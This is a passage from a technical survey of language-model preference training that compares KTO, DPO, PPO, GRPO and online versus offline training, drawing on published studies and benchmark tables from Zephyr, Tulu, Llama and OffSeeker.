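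KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats difficult examples. DPO gives almost full weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. In KTO, the corresponding weight is 0.25 at the start of training and only 0.02 for a response that is 4 points on the wrong side of the reference point. This low weight helps when the label is wrong, but it can also prevent KTO from learning from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

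### How KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models and three Llama models, from 1.4B to 30B parameters, on a mixture of three public preference datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad response. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the data.

After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with significant differences at 7B and 30B, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT tended to produce long, rambling answers. The 13B and 30B Llama models did as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. All methods used DPO's usual learning rate, but the researchers found that KTO generally works best at 2 to 10 times that rate, so the comparison may understate KTO's performance.

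The largest gap came from a different model. Starting from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7B chat model, the researchers trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback with each method:

| | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
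| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

KTO had a large lead over DPO, 13.5 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept most of it when trained on only one response from each pair. But KTO's score depended on the settings, ranging from 43.0 to 54.0 as beta or the weight on good examples changed, and the comparison lists only one DPO result. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5.

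To test whether KTO benefited from data that began as pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good responses before training Llama-7B, which left most bad responses without a matching good one. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. DPO was an easy baseline to beat, though, because in the paper's earlier tests preference training added almost nothing to SFT on models of up to 7B.

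They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of dialogues written by volunteers. Against the dataset's own responses, KTO had a win rate of 0.652 (90% confidence interval 0.616 to 0.688) and DPO 0.600 (0.563 to 0.637). The intervals overlap. If the two measurements are independent, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that KTO is better. KTO with one response per prompt, which used 72% less data, reached 0.631.

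Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback already labels each output as good or bad, especially when one label is much more common. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the labels have little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They think KTO did well in their tests because public datasets combine the views of many people who disagree.

Their argument about disagreement has a drawback. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model is 100 times as likely to write B as A. With a beta of 0.1, the labels multiply A's relative probability by only about 58, so the optimal DPO policy still writes B more often. The optimal KTO policy always writes A. This follows the majority's preference, but it means the reference model has no influence on the final policy, the same problem Azar and colleagues had criticized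 in DPO.

### Why DPO took months to catch on

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but the first model to make it widely known, Zephyr, came out in October. Nathan Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tulu 2, a set of models that another team released in November. In *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he attributed much of the delay to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Zephyr and Tulu 2 used $5\times10^{-7}$, while many practitioners started from a default of $3\times10^{-4}$, 600 times higher.

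Lambert also suspected that the data mattered. UltraFeedback appeared in October 2023, and both models used it. After the Zephyr team published settings that worked, the Tulu team used them on a model ten times larger, and its first 70B run succeeded. But as of November 2023, Lambert had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it.

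### Zephyr and Tulu 2: preferences from GPT-4

Zephyr used no human labels. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face describe its training in *Zephyr*. They first used SFT to train Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various models and rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. DPO ran for three epochs with a beta of 0.1. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics cards.

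The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86. To find out how much DPO contributed, Tunstall and colleagues compared shorter training runs. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on another benchmark, AlpacaEval:

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
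|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

One epoch of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench. The gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error, although the finished model reached 90.60%. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse, so the improvement came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. DPO without SFT failed, partly because the model did not learn the chat format.

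After one epoch, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, a clear sign of the overfitting that worried Azar and colleagues. Even so, two more epochs did not lower its benchmark scores.

In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, applied the same recipe to Llama 2 models of up to 70B parameters, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. The models first had SFT on about 326,000 examples. DPO then used UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings, and the 70B run took about seven days. The table shows scores before and after DPO:

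| Tulu 2 model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | TydiQA (multilingual) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO training was stable at 70B, and GPT-4 preferred the results, but the gains were mostly in open-ended conversation. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and code changed little, and the 70B model's average fell because it lost 17.8 points on multilingual questions. Ivison and colleagues attribute that loss to mostly English training data. The 70B model's answers on AlpacaEval also became 40% longer.

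In both projects, GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the main results. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own output, so part of the measured gain may reflect these biases.

The models' behavior also depended on more than their preference data. On a test that tries to provoke hateful text, Ivison and colleagues measured toxic output in 64% of Zephyr's responses and 0.5% of those from the 7B Tulu 2 model with DPO. The two had nearly the same DPO training, so the difference probably comes from their base models and SFT data. Tunstall and colleagues had trained Zephyr only to be helpful and did not address safety.

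### Llama: from PPO to repeated rounds of DPO

Meta's previous generation of models had used reinforcement learning. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected human preferences in batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Until the fourth, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best one, and the model is then trained on that answer with SFT. Meta then applied PPO after rejection sampling. Each PPO iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, and training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Splitting the model's weights across many machines initially made generation about 20 times slower.

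Meta's two accounts of Llama 3 list different methods. Meta (2024) listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO when it released the first 8B and 70B models in April 2024. It credited PPO and DPO with large improvements in reasoning and coding, but gave no figures. Interconnects' *Llama 3* noted that DPO was the only new method since Llama 2 and that most of the improvement came from cleaner data. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* reported more than 10 million human-annotated samples.

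In July, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a recipe of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and mentioned PPO only as a method Meta had explored. Both accounts may be accurate, since the July paper reports results for the newer Llama 3.1 models, including one with 405B parameters.

Meta preferred DPO because it wanted a simple procedure and considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. It also found that DPO needed less computation than PPO on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. Meta did not publish the numbers behind this comparison alongside the claim, so outsiders can't judge how well it tuned PPO.

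The Llama 3.1 recipe was iterative DPO, and it ran for six rounds:

1. Human annotators compared responses from two different recent models and rated how much better the preferred one was. They could also edit it to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The latest model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one for SFT.
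4. DPO then trained the model, mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta kept only pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better".

Each DPO run was offline, but the comparisons came from recent models, so the data stayed close to what the current policy would write. Llama 3.1 still depended on a reward model, although DPO itself did not use one.

Meta excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added an SFT loss on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that response from becoming less likely during training. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, 20 times Zephyr's, so DPO does not always require very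 low rates.

The 405B model scored 88.6 on IFEval, slightly above GPT-4o's 85.6. The 405B model's score reflects all six rounds and every training stage, so it doesn't measure DPO's contribution on its own.

By this time, DPO had also become common outside Meta. Alibaba trained its Qwen 2 models with SFT on 500,000 examples, followed by DPO. Raschka, who reviewed several such recipes, thought this combination was the most popular because it was easier to use than RLHF with PPO.

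### Tulu 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

Tulu 3, from November 2024, shows more clearly what DPO added, because the Allen Institute published scores for each stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 base models and again used AI preferences. GPT-4o rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Some responses came from Tulu 3's own SFT model and the rest from other models. This produced about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B model. In their tests, adding new prompts improved the results.

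They used a version of DPO that divides each response's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ by the response's length, to counter the tendency of preference data to reward long answers:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for most of their development work because it was simpler and faster than PPO. They then added a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model earns a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as it can for a mathematics problem or a precise instruction. The table shows the average benchmark score after each stage:

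| Tulu 3 model | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement over SFT at all three sizes. Unlike in Tulu 2, it helped with more than conversation. The 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0, and its IFEval score rose from 72.8 to 81.1. But its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2, and its coding scores fell by 2 to 3 points.

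RLVR added less on average but more on the skills it targeted. It raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by another 3.3 points. On the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

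## Does DPO match PPO when both are tuned well?

DPO is simpler than PPO, and by the end of 2023 it had produced strong open models in Zephyr and Tulu 2. But researchers generally understood that leading commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning. Lambert reported after many conversations, in the December 2023 Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, that the leading labs trained the reward model and the policy in separate steps, which DPO does not allow.

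The few direct comparisons were largely inconclusive. The Starling team saw no significant improvement from DPO on its 7B chat model, but the model it started from had already gone through another kind of offline preference training. Nvidia found a slight advantage for PPO, but its DPO learning rate was 18 times Zephyr's. Lambert expected it to take at least another six months to learn how the methods really differed.

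### Can DPO go wrong where PPO does not?

In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues, a group led from Tsinghua University, argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has a basic weakness and that earlier studies had used PPO badly. They began with a theorem. Suppose a reward model fits the preference data as well as possible and PPO then finds the exact optimum for it. The equations behind DPO imply that the resulting policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible. Every solution PPO can find this way therefore also minimizes the DPO loss, including bad solutions that come from a flawed reward model.

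The reverse is not always true. The counterexample has three possible responses and a dataset with a single pair, in which someone preferred response 1 to response 2:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's optimal policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities of $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

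$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever the policy gives the rejected response zero probability and the preferred response more than zero. A policy can therefore reach zero loss while putting 90% of its probability on a response that nobody has judged. PPO can't do this, because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

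The counterexample depends on the reference model giving response 3 zero probability. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so PPO can reach the same bad policy. Suppose the reference model gives response 3 a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly, and beta is 0.1. If the reward model scores response 2 extremely low and response 3 just 0.61 points above response 1, PPO's optimal policy also writes response 3 90% of the time. The dataset is consistent with those scores. Without zeros in the reference model, the two methods have the same possible solutions, and the practical question is which ones training tends to find.

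PPO has an advantage here because it generates responses during training. If the policy drifts towards responses outside the dataset, PPO samples them and the KL penalty pulls the policy back, a check that DPO lacks. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks that chose among eight responses to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO kept their probability low.

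### How did they compare on dialogue, safety and code?

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on language models. They included iterative DPO, with a reward model or a set of program tests labelling each round's new responses. The dialogue column shows scores from a separate reward model that played no part in training. The last column shows the share of CodeContests programming problems that a 34B model solved when it could submit ten programs for each:

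| Method | Dialogue score | Safe responses | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | 15.2% |
| RRHF | 0.523 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 22.4% |

PPO had the highest dialogue score, and iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. RRHF scored slightly below the SFT model. PPO's lead looked smaller in direct comparisons. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, but this difference could be due to chance. Human raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 36 to 28.

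Iterative DPO matched or beat PPO on safety, and on an older Llama model it reached 100.0% against PPO's 98.6%. PPO's answers were much more helpful, scoring 1.69 against iterative DPO's −2.96, relative to an existing public model. For ordinary DPO, however, the choice of data explains part of the difference in helpfulness. The researchers got DPO's 95.8% safety result by discarding every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, which lowered its helpfulness to −2.86. When they trained PPO on data filtered in the same way, its helpfulness fell to −8.04, and the model often refused to answer.

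DPO did much worse than PPO on code. After one epoch of DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote meaningless fragments. People wrote those programs, which are unlike what the model would write, and a further experiment suggests that this kind of mismatch hurts DPO much more than PPO. On APPS, another set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues replaced the 13B SFT reference model with the plain pre-trained version, which was further from the training data. DPO's average pass rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%.

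These coding tasks suit PPO particularly well because its reward came from running the model's programs against tests, not from an imperfect reward model. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label its pairs and still did worse than SFT. But on APPS it sampled only five programs per problem. When all five failed, the researchers took the chosen program from the dataset, so the training data still included code that the model had not written.

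### How much did tuning matter?

PPO was initially a poor choice for these coding problems. With a common set-up and a batch size of 64, it cut the 34B model's pass rate on introductory APPS problems to less than half that of SFT. Three changes, added one after another, turned this into an improvement:

| Method | Introductory APPS problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
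| With advantage normalization | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to keep their typical size constant. The moving reference model gradually follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point on tasks where it has a lot to learn. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO beat DPO even without them.

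Well-tuned PPO did not always beat SFT. On the same introductory problems, it scored 29.4% with a 7B code model, below SFT's 30.0%, but beat SFT by 2.7 points at 13B and by 5.8 points at 34B.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO, varying the batch size and beta but using only one learning rate. The dialogue score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as beta changed from 0.05 to 0.2, so a better beta would probably not have closed the gap. A different learning rate might have helped, since earlier users of DPO had a lot of trouble with this setting.

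### A smaller gap with the same preference data

In June 2024, the group behind Tulu 2 published a broader comparison. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started every run from the 13B Tulu 2 SFT model and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model directly with DPO. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it for PPO, with prompts from the same dataset. Both methods therefore had the same labels, although PPO also learned from new responses. Eleven benchmarks measured the results, and the table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

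| Skill | Average over five datasets | UltraFeedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Overall | +0.7 | +1.2 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The averages for individual skills are less reliable. Almost all of PPO's safety advantage came from Chatbot Arena, which made both models less safe than the SFT model but hurt DPO more. On the other four datasets, DPO was safer by an average of 0.2 points. The models trained with PPO were also far more likely to work through a problem step by step without being shown how, which may explain their gains in reasoning.

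Better data made a larger difference than PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Switching from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to UltraFeedback added 2.9 points, and switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one added a further 0.6, mostly from improvement in school mathematics.

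Lambert, who worked on the study, wrote in Interconnects that people in industry had privately told him PPO gave average gains well above 5%. His team wanted to find out whether it was missing something by relying on DPO. It couldn't reproduce gains of that size, and its early attempts to use PPO on other base models were less successful. Companies may have had better tools or measured performance on different tasks.

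Ivison and colleagues also didn't try to equalize compute. PPO used considerably more compute than DPO, and they did not measure how much DPO could have improved with the same amount. They used Zephyr's DPO settings, which had worked well across datasets in pilot runs, but adjusted PPO's KL penalty because it had a large effect.

### Is it the loss function or the fresh responses?

PPO's advantage could come from its loss function or from training on fresh responses. To separate the two, researchers need to change one and hold the other fixed.

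In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (May 2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model simulated human raters and labelled the original pairs of responses. The offline runs trained on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses from the policy, so online training had no additional information from the simulated raters.

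Online training still did better on all four datasets. It reached higher peak performance, and it generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The advantage was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs but used one fixed configuration online, so uneven tuning can't explain the advantage.

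Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. This helped on Chatbot Arena but made little difference elsewhere. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the timing of the data matters as well as its content.
- **Better responses.** Pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, produced only a slight improvement over SFT.
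- **Better judgment of pairs.** Offline policies ranked the pairs in the dataset correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies were no better than chance. The online policies nevertheless wrote better responses.
- **The form of the loss.** When the loss simply trained the model to imitate the winning response, online training kept its advantage on two of the three datasets tested.
- **Model size.** The gap shrank slowly as the policy grew to 11B parameters, but it did not disappear.

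Offline training did improve when the data was close to the starting model's own output. Datasets in which the SFT model had written at least one response in each pair worked better than those in which more advanced policies had written both. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues on code. A policy can learn most from comparisons between responses it might write, and a fixed dataset covers fewer of these as the policy changes.

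The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, and they did not include PPO. Tang and colleagues also rejected the conclusion that offline methods must do worse, because developers can refresh the dataset between runs. Meta refreshed its data this way over six rounds of DPO for Llama 3.1.

### How fresh do the responses need to be?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Meta, used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added a reinforcement learning algorithm to the comparison. It tested three versions of DPO. Offline DPO never updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses, online DPO gave it the latest weights after every training step, and "semi-online" DPO did so at longer intervals. The study compared these with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs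 no value model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and estimates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward.

For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and for general instructions, an 8B reward model scored them. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two tests of general helpfulness in which GPT-4 models act as judges:

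| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On Math500, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points, while online DPO and GRPO were 0.6 points apart. Online DPO and GRPO each won one of the other two tests. The offline run had started with responses from the model itself, so its lower scores came from data that went out of date, not from unfamiliar text written by other models.

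Training on slightly old responses matched fully online training on Math500, scoring 58.9% when the model generating the responses was updated only every 100 steps. This makes generation more efficient, because the model can write many responses in parallel while training continues. However, training was unstable at the same interval with the settings for general instructions.

When online DPO was used for mathematics, responses could become drastically shorter if the reference model stayed fixed, so Lanchantin and colleagues updated it during training, much as Xu and colleagues had done for PPO. The probability of the chosen responses did not fall substantially, and adding an SFT loss did not help. This probability often falls in offline DPO, so the decline may depend partly on where the responses come from.

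These results suggest that DPO's loss function is not the main reason offline DPO performs worse. But online DPO brings back two steps that DPO had removed, generating text during training and scoring it. The study also covered only one starting model.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical example that supports the same conclusion. In it, a single number between −4 and 4 determines the policy. RLHF and offline DPO earn the same true reward, with offline DPO settling between 0 and 2. Online DPO reaches 4 and earns more. The example proves that fresh responses can help even when RLHF has no advantage over offline DPO, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real language models.

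### When offline training may be good enough

Online training is especially expensive for agents that search the web, because every new attempt involves many searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of training an 8B research agent with GRPO. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers argued that developers could build a strong agent without online reinforcement learning.

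The researchers first trained their own agent, OffSeeker, with SFT on 33,000 recorded research sessions. The SFT model then made several attempts at each task, a stronger language model scored them, and the researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst. They used about 21,000 of these pairs for DPO. The pairs therefore came from the same model that DPO started from, a condition that had helped offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

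DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, which tests difficult web searches in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6 after DPO. This was slightly higher than the 25.5 scored by WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size trained with online reinforcement learning. But most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT, after which it already scored 24.2.

The best counterargument comes from the same table of results. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker but was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH. It beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. Reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of a 30B version of WebSailor from 28.3 to 44.1, far more than DPO added to OffSeeker, but it lowered DeepDive-9B's score from 15.7 to 15.1. All these agents had different training data, so the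 comparison can't isolate the effect of online training. Zhou and colleagues show that a small team can build a competitive agent offline, but they don't rule out that online training would have improved it.
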